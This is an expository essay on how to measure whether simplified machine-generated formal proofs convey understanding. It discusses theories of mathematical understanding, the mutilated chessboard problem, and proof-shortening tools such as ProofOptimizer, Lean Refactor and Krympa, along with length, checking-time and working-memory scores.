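# Measuring whether a cleaned-up machine solution conveys understanding

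## What a cleaned-up machine solution is, and what would count as understanding it

A machine solution is a proof, program or mathematical construction that an automated search or an AI model found and an exact checker accepted. An exact checker is a program that accepts or rejects a candidate by applying fixed rules. Many machine solutions are correct but nearly unreadable, so people, and increasingly other programs, rework them. Cleanup is any change that keeps the solution correct while making it shorter, better organised or better documented. The raw version is the solution before cleanup.

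Cleaning up a solution makes it easier to store, maintain and recheck, but may not help a reader learn how to solve similar problems. Measuring whether it does requires an account of what readers who understand a solution have that other readers lack.

### How a search produces a solution

The search program proposes a candidate solution or the next step of one, and the checker accepts or rejects it. The search keeps what passes and tries something else when a step fails. In systems that learn, the checker's result is also the training signal. No reader is involved in this loop. The checker gives the same result for a proof with forty useless lines as for one with none, so nothing pushes the search towards the shorter proof.

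The effect is easy to see in proofs written for Lean, a programming language and proof assistant whose small kernel checks every step of a formal proof. In *Proofs and the tools they use*, Macbeth (2025) compared Lean proofs of competition problems, taken from technical reports on AI provers, with her own versions. Much of one AI solution was irrelevant to the result. The systems also repeatedly failed to use the full strength of Lean's automation, the commands that run a standard algorithm on a whole subproblem. Macbeth attributes this to developers training the systems only to produce proofs, without rewarding short or good ones. Older kinds of search show the same effect on a larger scale. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, observes that some programs that test whether a logical formula has a solution produce proofs terabytes long.

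### What Lean checks and what it leaves open

A Lean development contains definitions, a statement and a proof. Lean's kernel checks that each step of the proof follows from what came before and that the whole proof establishes the statement as written, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians' use of Lean, gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, and the mistake would surface only when someone tried to prove it.

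A subtler mismatch occurs when the code proves a true statement other than the advertised theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts. Xena counts 290 theorems among them that come with Lean code, and for around 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI never claimed that it did). One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. Comparing the formal statement with the claim can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement alone rests on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions.

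Someone also has to run the check. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. The mathematician who wrote the Xena post ran out of memory trying to compile it and succeeded only on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The kernel is also a program, and it has had a soundness bug, an error that could let it accept an invalid proof.

These gaps all concern whether a valid proof of the right theorem exists. Closing all of them would tell a reader that the steps are valid, but not why they are there. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told The Indian Express that a result also contributes the intuition it offers and the techniques behind it. A checker's acceptance of a proof is not evidence of either.

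Lean makes cleanup safe because an editor can delete a line, recompile, and immediately see whether the proof is still valid, as long as the statement and definitions have not changed. This is a large part of why programs can do some of the cleanup unaided.

### Kinds of cleanup

The possible changes differ in how far they reach into the argument. From the shallowest to the deepest:

1. Deleting unused parts. The editor removes lemmas, assumptions and steps on which the conclusion does not depend.
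2. Shortening steps. One stronger command or a tighter calculation takes the place of a run of small moves. Macbeth rewrote one school algebra problem so that the proof clears denominators and then solves a linear equation.
3. Naming and documenting. Meaningful names replace machine-made labels, and comments state what each part is for.
4. Extracting lemmas. The editor takes a passage out of the proof, states what it establishes as a separate result, and cites that result wherever the proof needs it.
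5. Reorganising. The order, the grouping and the definitions change while the underlying idea stays. Mathematicians do this to their own work as a matter of course, and Avigad likens it to what software engineers call refactoring. Richard Dedekind published four versions of his proof that ideals in rings of algebraic integers factor uniquely.
6. Replacing the argument. The editor discards the proof and supplies a different one for the same theorem.

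Surface tidiness is improvement in length, naming, layout or documentation that gives a reader no new ability. Strategy is the plan behind the choice of steps, which would guide a reader through a related problem.

Deeper cleanup doesn't always reveal more of a solution's strategy. A single good comment can explain the whole plan, and a completely new argument can be short and opaque. One of Macbeth's alternative solutions, for an inequality about the sides of a triangle from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad, fits in two sentences: a certain three-term expression is clearly nonnegative, and expanding and halving it gives the result. Anyone can check this proof, but it contains no hint of how someone would think of the expression.

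Exposing strategy can also make a text longer. Avigad compares two proofs that the product of two sums of two squares is again a sum of two squares. The first multiplies out (a² + b²)(c² + d²), adds and subtracts 2abcd, and regroups the terms as (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². It needs only school algebra, but Avigad finds that it leaves the result mysterious. The second proof introduces the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where i² = −1. It defines the norm of a + bi as its product with its conjugate a − bi, which equals a² + b², and shows that the norm of a product is the product of the norms. The theorem then follows in one line. The second proof needs more machinery, which is fundamental to modern number theory.

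### Understanding as a set of abilities

Most mathematicians have checked a proof line by line without feeling that they understood it. Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that most readers want to know why the steps come in that order, and don't think they have understood the proof if the order seems arbitrary. Several philosophers have tried to say what is missing in such cases.

Avigad holds that understanding consists in abilities. On his view, understanding a proof includes being able to justify each inference and to discover the proof and others like it. He argues partly from ordinary usage. A teacher who is asked what it means to say that a student understands complex analysis will describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can apply. In 2008 he listed eleven abilities that people commonly have in mind when they say someone understands a proof, including giving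 a high-level outline, separating the key steps from the routine ones, saying why a step was to be expected, showing where the proof needs each hypothesis, and generalising the result.

That list is open-ended, which is a drawback for scoring. Hamami and Morris (2024), in *Understanding in mathematics*, propose a tighter criterion, that a reader understands a proof if and only if the reader has rationally reconstructed its plan. (Hamami and Morris (2019), in *Plans and Planning in Mathematical Proofs*, credit the logician John Alan Robinson with connecting understanding, explanation and plan directly.) A plan is a tree whose root is the intention to prove the theorem. Each intention branches into more specific ones until only single inferences remain.

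Reconstruction has a tracking part and a rationality part. Their toy example is the theorem that n² + 3n is even for every integer n. The proof treats even n and odd n separately, and in each case factors out a 2. A reader completes the tracking part by recovering this tree of two cases, with the substitution and algebra in each. For the rationality part, she has to find the reasons behind the branching. Here that means seeing for herself why it is sensible to try splitting into even and odd, which is easy for anyone who has met the method before and perhaps not for anyone else.

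The tree also allows for degrees of understanding. Hamami and Morris propose measuring how much of the plan a reader has reconstructed, optionally giving more weight to the harder decisions. They leave it to empirical work to determine how much a reader must reconstruct before we can say without qualification that they understand.

In *The Mark of Understanding*, Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2021) give the most general form of the ability view, on which a subject understands something when the subject has sufficient abilities appropriate to it in a given context. The plural "abilities" is deliberate. A student can memorise the answers to one or several questions, but will be found out when asked to explain an answer in other words, apply it elsewhere, correct someone's mistake, or say what would happen if an assumption changed. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove hold that rote learning falls short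 because it prepares the student for so few of these tasks, and that explaining the failure doesn't require something missing inside the student beyond the abilities themselves.

### The rival view, and why tests measure abilities

The rival view is that understanding means grasping why the theorem holds. The epistemologist Linda Zagzebski describes understanding as grasping structure, and Stephen Grimm as seeing how the parts of a structure depend on one another. A related debate in the philosophy of mathematics goes back to Mark Steiner, who distinguished proofs that explain a theorem from proofs that only establish it. The view is appealing because it seems natural to suppose that something in a person's mind causes their abilities. Many people would also say that they can tell by introspection when they have grasped the point of a proof.

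Delarivière and Van Kerkhove reply that nobody can inspect such a state in another person except through what that person says and does. Nor can anyone decide which mental state is the right one for understanding, for example, the irrationality of the square root of 2 without asking what that state enables a person to do. If an extremely competent person turned out to have an unexpected inner picture, we would widen our idea of the right picture rather than deny that the person understood. The feeling of having understood is also a poor guide. People overestimate both what they were able to do in the past and how correct they are now, and writers on the subject widely agree that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

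One could fairly object that no one observes an ability directly either, since it concerns what a person would do in circumstances that may never arise. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove concede this, but argue that an observed performance is part of an ability and not part of a mental state. Each performance is a sample of the ability, so further performances can correct an estimate based on earlier ones. This seems right, and it means that a test with a single task supports only a weak conclusion, because one task is only one sample.

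The two camps disagree less about how to measure understanding than about what it is. Grimm himself writes that a person who grasps such dependences will characteristically be able to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. Defenders of the grasp view can therefore accept a test built from such questions as evidence of grasp, while defenders of the ability view treat the same answers as part of the understanding itself. They still disagree about tacit competence. Zagzebski holds that nobody can understand without being aware of understanding. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove hold that a person who can do something but cannot explain it understands it to a lower degree. A test that only asks readers to explain a proof would miss that person's understanding.

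A machine solution may have no plan behind it for a reader to recover. Hamami and Morris consider proofs that come from language models and answer that a reader can proceed as if a rational planner had written them. They note that, from the outside, such a reader is constructing a plan. Their account still holds, but measurement becomes harder. If a strong reader studies a proof written without a plan and ends up with an excellent plan, this shows that the proof admits one, but not how much of it came from the text. A test has to separate the effect of the text from the reader's contribution, which is the part of the success that the reader supplied and the text did not.

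### The chessboard with two corners missing

If two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed from an 8 by 8 chessboard, 31 dominoes, each lying on two adjacent squares, cannot cover the remaining 62 squares. The computer scientist McCarthy (1964) stated this in formal logic and offered it as a challenge to people who write proof programs. He expected them to find it very difficult because he did not see how to translate the counting argument behind the usual proof into their methods. Researchers in automated reasoning still use the problem. It has very different kinds of proof, three of which are useful here.

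The first is an exhaustive case tree. It starts at the top right corner, which is still on the board, and goes through the squares row by row from right to left. The domino on the first uncovered square can extend only left or down, since the scan has already dealt with everything above and to the right. Each choice opens a branch, and a branch ends when the next uncovered square has no free neighbour. The proof is complete when every branch has ended this way. On a 4 by 4 board with the same two corners missing, the tree has six dead ends and a person can draw it in a few minutes, but the tree grows very quickly with the size of the board. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) cites the result that any proof of the n by n problem by resolution, a basic inference rule in automated reasoning, must have exponential size, and case trees of this kind translate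 into resolution proofs. A patient reader could verify the 8 by 8 tree branch by branch and still be unable to explain why the board can't be tiled, except by saying that every attempt fails.

Symmetry shortens the tree. A reflection in the diagonal joining the board's two surviving corners swaps the missing squares and keeps the top right corner in place, but turns the domino extending left from that corner into the one extending down. Any tiling in one branch would therefore give a tiling in the other, so the proof can drop one of them. On the 4 by 4 board, this reduces the number of dead ends from six to two. Stronger proof systems exploit symmetry far more thoroughly and avoid the exponential growth. A reader of the symmetric tree learns that a reflection can save half a search, but not why the board can't be tiled.

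The colouring argument supplies a strategy, which is to find a quantity that every piece keeps in balance and then show that the region is out of balance. Every domino covers one black and one white square, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. But the two missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The same argument proves that no tiling exists for the 10 by 10 version, or when any two squares of the same colour are removed, whereas the case tree has to be rebuilt each time.

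An editor can turn the case tree into the symmetric tree by shortening it. The colouring argument requires replacing the proof, because deleting, renaming or regrouping parts of the tree cannot introduce a colouring. Such a replacement is arguably a new solution rather than a cleanup. The distinction matters little to the reader but a good deal for credit, since the strategy then comes from whoever found the new argument, and the original search may have contributed only the knowledge that the theorem is true.

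A proof's small size does not show that it uses the colouring argument either. *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) describes machine proofs of the n by n problem that use formulas for modular arithmetic. Extracting reusable lemmas makes these proofs more than nine times smaller at n = 1000, and from n = 380 upwards they are smaller than the formula that states the problem. It is still unknown whether a person who worked through one of these proofs would learn an argument they could use on the next board.

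### What any test needs

A test of understanding needs a task that requires one of the abilities above and a score that two markers would agree on. For the chessboard, the task might be to decide whether dominoes can tile a new board and to prove the answer. The score might be the share of readers who produce a correct proof within an hour.

A score alone is weak evidence that the solution conveyed understanding, because some people will solve the new board by using the famous colouring trick they already know or by thinking of it on the spot. The test therefore needs comparison groups made up of different people, since reading one version would affect how someone does after reading another. One group studies the cleaned-up version, another studies the raw version, and a third sees only the theorem statement. Where a human-written solution exists, a fourth group studies that.

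Write s for the average score of a group. The difference s(cleaned) − s(raw) is the effect of the cleanup. The difference s(cleaned) − s(statement) is the effect of having the text at all, with prior knowledge and native wit subtracted. With a human-written solution one can also compute

(s(cleaned) − s(statement)) / (s(human) − s(statement)),

the fraction of the human text's benefit that the cleaned-up version delivers. This makes sense only when the human text does help, so that the denominator is clearly above zero.

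Suppose, using invented scores, that 40 per cent of readers succeed with the bare statement, 40 per cent with the case tree, 50 per cent with the symmetric tree and 90 per cent with the colouring argument, which is the human-written solution. The symmetric tree then provides a fifth of the available benefit, or 10 percentage points out of a possible 50. Four in five of its successes would have happened without it, so someone who saw only the 50 per cent might mistake it for a moderately good explanation.

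Comparing scores with the raw version also guards against crediting the cleanup for a high score when a careful reader could already have found the strategy in the raw proof. Cleanup may even lower the score, for instance by deleting an unused lemma that pointed towards the idea.

Measures that inspect only the text, such as a line count, don't need readers. They still need the same comparisons, as well as evidence that the measure rises and falls with something readers can do. If no person has proved a new theorem, there is no human-written solution to compare against. A test can then show that one version helps readers more than another, but it can't show how much a good explanation would have helped them.

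## Length and readability scores

A program that cleans up proofs needs a score it can compute thousands of times without human input. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) uses Lean Refactor Arena, a set of 60 tasks in which a program must improve an existing Lean proof without changing the theorem statement. The properties to improve are the length of the source, the computation needed to check it and its compatibility with different versions of Lean. All three matter to people who maintain proof libraries. The argument for treating them as signs of readability is that a shorter proof leaves a reader less to work through, which is true but may be weak support.

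### What the scores count

Length usually means a count of tokens, which are the words, numbers and symbols of the code. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) counts tokens after removing the theorem statement and the comments. A long name counts the same as a short one, which is sensible because a character count would favour cryptic names. But choosing clearer names doesn't change the score, and neither does adding or removing a comment, even one that explains the whole plan of a proof.

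Automated provers for equations produce a list of inferences, so the natural score for their proofs is the number of steps, regardless of the size of the formulas in each step.

Checking time is the time Lean takes to verify a proof. This time varies from run to run, so researchers also use heartbeats, a repeatable count of the work Lean does. A short proof can be slow to check, because a single short command can start a very long computation. Gu and colleagues found that length and heartbeats generally rise together, while *Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between length and time.

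The most recent score estimates how many intermediate results a reader has to keep in mind at once. It comes closest to modeling the reader, but like the other scores, it uses only the text.

### How ProofOptimizer shortens a proof

AI provers trained only on correctness produce the longest raw proofs. One of them, Seed-Prover, solved Problem 1 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with a 4,357-line Lean proof that has 16 times as many characters as the informal proof. ProofOptimizer, a system for shortening such proofs, is built around a language model that is small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters.

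The process starts with a linter, a program that flags suspect code. It removes every command that leaves the state of the proof unchanged. This shortens the average proof from 334 tokens to 302 in miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, and from 1,468 to 1,359 in PutnamBench, which draws on the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The removed commands account for less than a tenth of the tokens in each benchmark.

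The language model does the rest. Nobody had a large collection of long Lean proofs paired with short ones, so Gu and colleagues made their own training data. They turned written solutions into Lean outlines, extracted each step as a separate theorem, and discarded the theorems that Lean's automation could prove immediately. An existing AI prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, then proved 145,000 of the remaining 307,000.

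Gu and colleagues trained the model on these proofs in three rounds of expert iteration. In each round, the model writes four candidate simplifications of each proof, and Lean rejects the invalid ones. The shortest valid candidate becomes a training example if it is at most 80 per cent as long as the original, a threshold meant to stop the model from learning trivial edits. After training on these examples, the model starts the next round from the shortened proofs.

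They also tried reinforcement learning after the second round. If x is the original proof, y the candidate and |x| the number of tokens in x, a valid candidate that is no longer than the original earns

(|x| − |y|) / |x|,

the fraction of the proof that it removes. Anything else earns zero. With one attempt per proof, this raised the average reduction on miniF2F from 49.0 to 63.6 per cent, measured from the linted proofs. With 32 attempts, the version trained by expert iteration alone was slightly better (72.3 against 70.9 per cent), because reinforcement learning had made the model's attempts more alike.

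The last stage is repeated shortening. In each round, the model writes 64 candidates, the program keeps the shortest valid one, and the next round starts from that. After six rounds, the model does two more with 1,024 candidates each.

| Proofs | Raw tokens | Tokens after shortening | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, 194 proofs | 334 (mean) | 75 (mean) | 87.9% |
| PutnamBench, 75 proofs | 1,468 (mean) | 811 (mean) | 57.2% |
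| IMO 2025, Problem 1 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 43.8% |
| IMO 2025, Problem 3 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 51.7% |
| IMO 2025, Problem 4 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 50.1% |
| IMO 2025, Problem 5 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 53.8% |

The first two percentages are averages over proofs, so a proof of 60 tokens counts as much as one of 2,000. If we compare mean lengths instead, the reductions are 78 and 45 per cent. Long proofs are harder to shorten, and readers need the most help with them. Gu and colleagues report an average of 49 per cent for the four Olympiad proofs.

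Those four proofs were too long for the model to handle whole, so Gu and colleagues split them into their component theorems (80 for Problem 1) and shortened the proof of each theorem separately. They kept every component statement, including any that were redundant. In Hamami and Morris's terms, the cleanup shortened only the lower branches of the plan and left the upper ones as Seed-Prover had produced them. It took about 3,000 hours of processor time per problem on high-end AI chips.

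### What the shortened proofs lost and kept

The published examples are more informative than the averages. One is the triangle inequality from the 1983 Olympiad that Macbeth proved in two sentences. The raw machine proof passes 18 facts to a Lean command for nonlinear arithmetic, and the shortened version passes six: three products of positive quantities and three squares. The shortening helps a reader by showing which facts are enough.

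In another example, the task is to prove that abc = −56 from three linear equations in a, b and c. The raw version subtracts pairs of equations to get b = a + 6 and c = a + 11, finds a = −4, and computes b = 2 and c = 7. It is clumsy and 214 tokens long, but a pupil could learn elimination from it. The shortened version, at 11 tokens, states that a = −4 and leaves everything else to automation. A pupil would learn nothing from it, but an experienced Lean user might reasonably prefer it because it shows that the problem is routine for two standard commands.

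Shortening can also remove a fact that is more general than the theorem. In a problem from the 2015 Putnam competition, a sequence starts with 1 and 2 (terms 0 and 1), and each later term is four times the previous term minus the one before that. Part of the task is to show that 181 divides term 2015. The raw version first proves that, modulo 181, every term is the negative of the term ten places earlier. Since 181 divides term 5, it also divides terms 15, 25 and so on up to 2015. The shortened version proves this by induction on those terms alone and never states the general pattern. This cuts the proof from 324 tokens to 82, but readers would need further work to find the remainder of an arbitrary term, which the general pattern lets them find from the first ten terms.

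These examples show that a reader can gain or lose something useful from the same reduction in length. They don't establish how often each outcome occurs, and Gu and colleagues didn't classify their proofs this way.

### Checking time

Most of the shortened proofs are also faster to check. On PutnamBench, 50 of the 75 became more than 10 per cent faster, including 22 that became more than 50 per cent faster. On miniF2F, 114 of the 194 became more than 10 per cent faster, including 56 that became more than 50 per cent faster. Among the Olympiad proofs, the proof of Problem 5 checked 1.81 times as fast and that of Problem 4 checked 1.25 times as fast. Checking times for Problems 1 and 3 hardly changed, although the proof of Problem 3 was half as long as before.

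A minority of proofs became far slower when shortened. One miniF2F proof went from 4.9 seconds to 74.6. The theorem concerns two whole numbers, and the raw version goes through each possible value of the first, from 1 to 71. For each value, it runs a fast arithmetic command before trying values of the second number, and this command settles 69 of the 71 cases. The shortened version leaves out that command, which was the only step that narrowed the search, and searches all pairs.

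Lu and colleagues remeasured ProofOptimizer's published proofs on miniF2F and found that checking time rose by an average of about 13 per cent relative to the originals, even though it fell by an average of about a second per proof. This can happen when a few proofs become many times slower. Their own system did worse when it optimised only for length, doubling the average relative checking time on miniF2F. Optimising for checking time avoids this problem and still shortens proofs almost as much. When Gu and colleagues reran their procedure to minimise heartbeats, no miniF2F proof needed more heartbeats than before, and the average length still fell by 81 per cent.

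However, a proof that checks quickly isn't necessarily easy to read. One theorem states that if x is a negative integer and 24x leaves remainder 15 on division by 1199, then x is at most −449. The raw version has a comment describing its method, then checks every value from −448 to −1. The shortened version is one command and runs five times as fast. Neither contains the short argument a person would want. Since 24 × 50 = 1200 leaves remainder 1, multiplying by 50 undoes the multiplication by 24. So x must leave the same remainder as 15 × 50 = 750, and the largest negative number that does is −449.

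### Evidence about readers

Gu and colleagues motivate their work by the difficulty people have understanding long proofs, but they tested no human readers. In their closest experiment, they trained one copy of a language model on raw proofs, averaging 147 tokens, and another on shortened proofs of the same theorems, averaging 85. The second copy did about 2 per cent better on miniF2F, a result they present as preliminary. This is a reason to train provers on shorter proofs, but the improvement may not come from clearer ideas, because the raw set also included some extremely long proofs that may have disrupted training.

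Lean Refactor barely improves on ProofOptimizer's reduction on miniF2F (88.4 against 87.9 per cent), but does much better on the longer proofs of PutnamBench (70.4 against 57.2 per cent). It gives an existing model a searchable collection of 9,237 refactoring strategies, each with notes on when to apply it, rather than training a model. On research libraries written by people, its average reductions were between 20 and 34 per cent. Part of the gap arises because research proofs depend on many other lemmas and are harder to edit, but part of it is surely that people leave less padding. A large reduction may therefore reflect how bad the raw version was more than how good the new one is.

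Lu and colleagues found that the shortened proof depends on fewer other results in 42 to 67 per cent of cases, and they take this as evidence that the logic has become simpler and the proof more readable. Fewer dependencies plausibly mean simpler logic, but readability has to be tested with readers, and none of their three main measures (length, checking time and compatibility) does that.

### Krympa and the Equational Theories Project

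In one well-known case a mathematician asked publicly for a better proof. Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to work out which algebraic laws imply which others. The laws concern magmas, sets with a single operation ◇ about which nothing else is assumed. The first phase of the project covered laws that use ◇ at most four times. One of its results is that law 650,

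x = x ◇ (y ◇ ((z ◇ x) ◇ y)),

implies law 448,

x = x ◇ (y ◇ (z ◇ (x ◇ z))).

The automated prover Vampire found a 62-step proof that nobody could understand, and Tao challenged people to find another by any means. The proof from Twee, a prover that specialises in equations, took 137 steps.

In *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)*, Kondylidou, Blanchette and Heule (2026) describe Krympa, a tool that cuts Vampire's proof to 20 steps. They start from the observation that Vampire searches for a proof by generating a vast number of consequences until one settles the question. There was therefore no reason to expect the proof it found to be short.

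Krympa first turns Vampire's proof by contradiction into a direct proof, so that each intermediate equation becomes a possible lemma. It then gives each lemma to both provers in several forms. One form supplies only the original law, in case there is a completely different route to the lemma. Another also supplies all the earlier lemmas. A third replaces part of the lemma with a new variable, to test whether the more general equation holds. In a worked example, y ◇ (y ◇ y) becomes y ◇ v, where v can be anything.

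The tool then tries to assemble a complete proof from up to three segments. It picks a lemma near the end of the original proof and an earlier lemma that it depends on. It uses both provers to search for the shortest proof of the earlier lemma, of the later lemma from the earlier one, and of the conclusion from the later one, then joins the results. It repeats this for many pairs of lemmas and keeps the proof with the fewest steps. For law 448, 13 of the 20 steps came from Twee and seven from Vampire.

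Kondylidou and colleagues also ran Krympa on 1,431 implications from the project. The average proof length fell from 6.6 steps to 4.5. Among the 117 proofs that originally had at least 15 steps, the average fell from 26.3 to 11.4, and one proof went from 151 steps to 10.

They conclude that the shorter proofs are "arguably easier to understand by humans and sometimes more general." A proof becomes more general when Krympa replaces a special case of a lemma with a version that has a new variable and so covers more situations. Krympa does this when that version has the shortest proof. They don't report how often that happened.

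The claim about understanding rests on the step count and on the form of the proofs, which are direct and divided into lemmas. Both probably help someone who wants to follow the derivation, but Kondylidou and colleagues did not test the proofs on readers. Krympa selects lemmas only because they reduce the total step count, and the steps can be large. One line of the 20-step proof contains eight copies of T, an abbreviation for x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ x). Kondylidou and colleagues mention term size as a further measure to consider, and credit the suggestion to Bruno Le Floch, who also worked on the challenge.

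A rival proof shows the limits of counting steps. Michael Kinyon used another prover to prove in 24 steps that law 650 implies x = x ◇ y, meaning that the operation returns whatever is on its left. Every expression therefore equals its first variable, so law 448 follows directly, as does every other law whose two sides begin with the same variable. A reader who knows this result can immediately tell which laws follow from law 650, but it does not appear among Krympa's nine lemmas. The two counts come from different provers, so a difference of four steps may mean little, but a program that minimises steps would still choose the 20-step proof.

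### Load on working memory

The scores so far measure the amount of text in a proof. *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory* (Lindsay, Kaliszyk and Rizkallah, 2026) keeps the length the same and changes the order of the steps. It compares a proof to a lecture in which the lecturer writes each intermediate result on a blackboard and erases it after its last use. Even a short lecture is hard to follow if the board is constantly crowded.

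Metamath is a proof system with a very simple checker, and it stores steps in the order that suits the checker. In one proof, labelled prmunb, the first step introduces a fact that the proof doesn't use until step 48.

The cost function comes from a game with pebbles. Each step of the proof is a point in a network, with arrows from the steps it relies on. Deriving a result places a pebble on its point, and the pebble comes off once every step that needs the result has been carried out. If |Pₜ| is the number of pebbles on the network after step t, the two costs are

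peak load = the largest |Pₜ|, and
cumulative load = |P₁| + |P₂| + … + |Pₙ|.

For a proof that derives χ from three premises (ψ, φ, and "φ implies that ψ implies χ"), Metamath lists ψ first, then the other two premises, then the intermediate result "ψ implies χ", then χ. The pebble counts are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, with a peak of 3 and a total of 9. Moving ψ to just after "ψ implies χ" changes the counts to 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, which lowers the peak to 2 and the total to 7. The steps are the same, but the reader no longer has to remember ψ while following the derivation of "ψ implies χ".

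Finding the best order by brute force is infeasible for larger proofs, so Lindsay and colleagues use rules of thumb. Most of these put the heaviest branch of an argument first, while there is little else to remember. They applied the rules to 47,248 proofs in Metamath's main library. In proofs where each result is used once, the combination they favour reduced the average peak load by 12 per cent and the average cumulative load by 14 per cent, compared with 24 and 25 per cent in the remaining proofs. For prmunb, the peak load fell from 9 to 6 and the cumulative load from 224 to 137.

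The measures sometimes conflict. In one proof, the new order lowers the total load from 31 to 27 but raises the peak load from 3 to 4. In another, both loads fall, but the average distance between a result and its use grows from 2.6 steps to 2.7. Karol Pąk, in earlier work on readable proofs, recommends keeping that distance small. Each measure is a reasonable guess about what makes a proof hard to follow, and when they conflict, only readers can decide between them.

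Lindsay and colleagues call the cumulative load a proxy for sustained effort and point out that, in the blackboard picture, someone else has decided what to erase. A reader on their own has to work out which results will matter later. A pebble also counts the same whether it stands for a single symbol or for a formula that fills a line. They ran no tests with readers, but they cite 2012 experiments by Pąk and Aleksy Schubert on how the order of steps affects readability.

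### Whether tidier texts are easier to understand

Software engineering offers the most direct test of scores like these, because programmers have used length and complexity metrics for decades. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino et al., 2021) compares 121 metrics, covering the code, its documentation and the developers' backgrounds, with 444 evaluations of code by 63 developers. In each evaluation, a developer said whether they understood a piece of code and, if so, answered questions about it. None of the metrics captured understandability, including those designed to measure readability or complexity. Statistical models that combined several metrics did somewhat better, but not well enough for practical use.

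The questions in that study were about what a piece of code does, which is easier to answer than what strategy lies behind it. It would be surprising if the same kind of metric failed on the easier questions but succeeded on the harder ones. However, the code came from ordinary software and was never bloated the way raw machine proofs are, so the study could have missed an effect of removing extreme padding.

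Experiments on the presentation of proofs give mixed results. In *Multimedia Resources Designed to Support Learning from Written Proofs*, Roy, Inglis and Alcock (2017) gave one group of students a university proof with audio commentary and animation that directed attention to the logical links, and gave another group the ordinary written version. The groups did about equally well on an immediate comprehension test, but a later test showed that the multimedia group had retained less. A second experiment recorded eye movements and found that students with the multimedia version put in less effort when they weren't listening to the commentary. Roy and colleagues suggest that the support disrupted students' own efforts to organise new information.

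The multimedia proofs are a single format with a soundtrack, which a cleanup program doesn't add, so they are limited evidence about cleaned-up solutions. They do show that the timing of a test matters. An immediate test would have shown no harm from the multimedia proofs, and students might well have rated them highly.

Structured proofs are closer to what a reorganising program could produce. In 1983 the mathematician Uri Leron proposed presenting proofs from the top down, with an overview of the main idea first and the details at lower levels. This layout makes the plan explicit, so it ought to help if presentation alone can convey strategy. Fuller and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, found that students who read structured versions were better at identifying a good summary of the proof, but had no clear advantage on other kinds of question. This is a partial success,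 since knowing the outline is one of the abilities on Avigad's list. Because a format can help with one ability and not clearly with others, a test should report abilities separately instead of giving one overall comprehension score.

Asking mathematicians whether the result looks good may not be an adequate substitute for such experiments. Inglis and Aberdein (2015), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, asked 255 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and to rate how well each of 80 adjectives described it. The ratings varied along four dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. Beauty and simplicity were almost entirely unrelated. The study measured opinions, not comprehension, but it undermines the assumption that a proof with one virtue will have the others. An expert who calls a shortened proof simple may mean only that it isn't intricate.

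### What a length score can settle

Length limits how much a reader can get through. At one second per token, the raw proof of Problem 1 from the 2025 Olympiad would take ten hours to read, and the shortened one a little under six. Length alone therefore shows that neither version can convey much as a whole in a one-hour test. A large reduction also shows that most of the raw proof didn't reflect the difficulty of the theorem, since Lean accepts a proof without it. A program's failure to shorten a proof is weaker evidence that its length reflects the theorem's difficulty, because a much shorter proof may exist that the program couldn't find.

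Below the ceiling, length is a poor guide to whether a solution conveys the strategy. On the 4 by 4 chessboard, the reflection cut the case tree from six dead ends to two, a 67 per cent reduction that beats ProofOptimizer's average on PutnamBench. Checking time should also fall, since there are fewer branches to check. The reader doesn't have to remember much, because they follow one branch at a time and track at most six dominoes. The cleanup succeeds by every score in common use, but the shorter tree still doesn't contain the strategy.

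The colouring argument does convey understanding, but it might well get a worse score. A formal version has to define the colours, prove that each domino covers one square of each, and count the squares. On such a small board, that could easily take more tokens than a search tree with two dead ends, and a program that keeps the shortest valid candidate would then discard the colouring argument. On large boards the colouring argument is shorter, but shortening a search tree only produces smaller trees, so the model would have to propose the colouring in a single step. Description length, which also counts definitions and which some theorists connect with insight, would change the scores but wouldn't help the model find the colouring.

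## Compression as a measure of insight

Scores that count the tokens of a proof leave out the definitions and lemmas it cites. Description length, the number of symbols or bits needed to state something in a fixed language, can include them. Compressing a collection of proofs then means lowering the combined description length of the proofs and the library they rely on. This relates to insight because someone who has grasped a pattern needs to state it only once. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld (2019) gives the example of a long sequence alternating between 0 and 1. Nobody would memorise it digit by digit, because the first digit and the rule are enough to write it out.

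### The two-part code

The minimum description length principle turns this idea into a score. It compares hypotheses H about some data D by the total

L(H) + L(D given H),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D given H) is the length of whatever someone who knows H still needs in order to reproduce the data. For the alternating sequence, H is the rule, and the remainder consists of the first digit and the number of digits.

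For a collection of proofs, D is the full text of the proofs and H is a library of definitions and lemmas. L(D given H) is the length of the proofs after an editor rewrites them to cite the library. Leaving out L(H) would make the score useless, because the best library would then contain every proof in full and each rewritten proof would be a single citation. With both terms included, a library entry improves the score only if it shortens the proofs by more than its own length, which usually happens when it describes something several proofs share.

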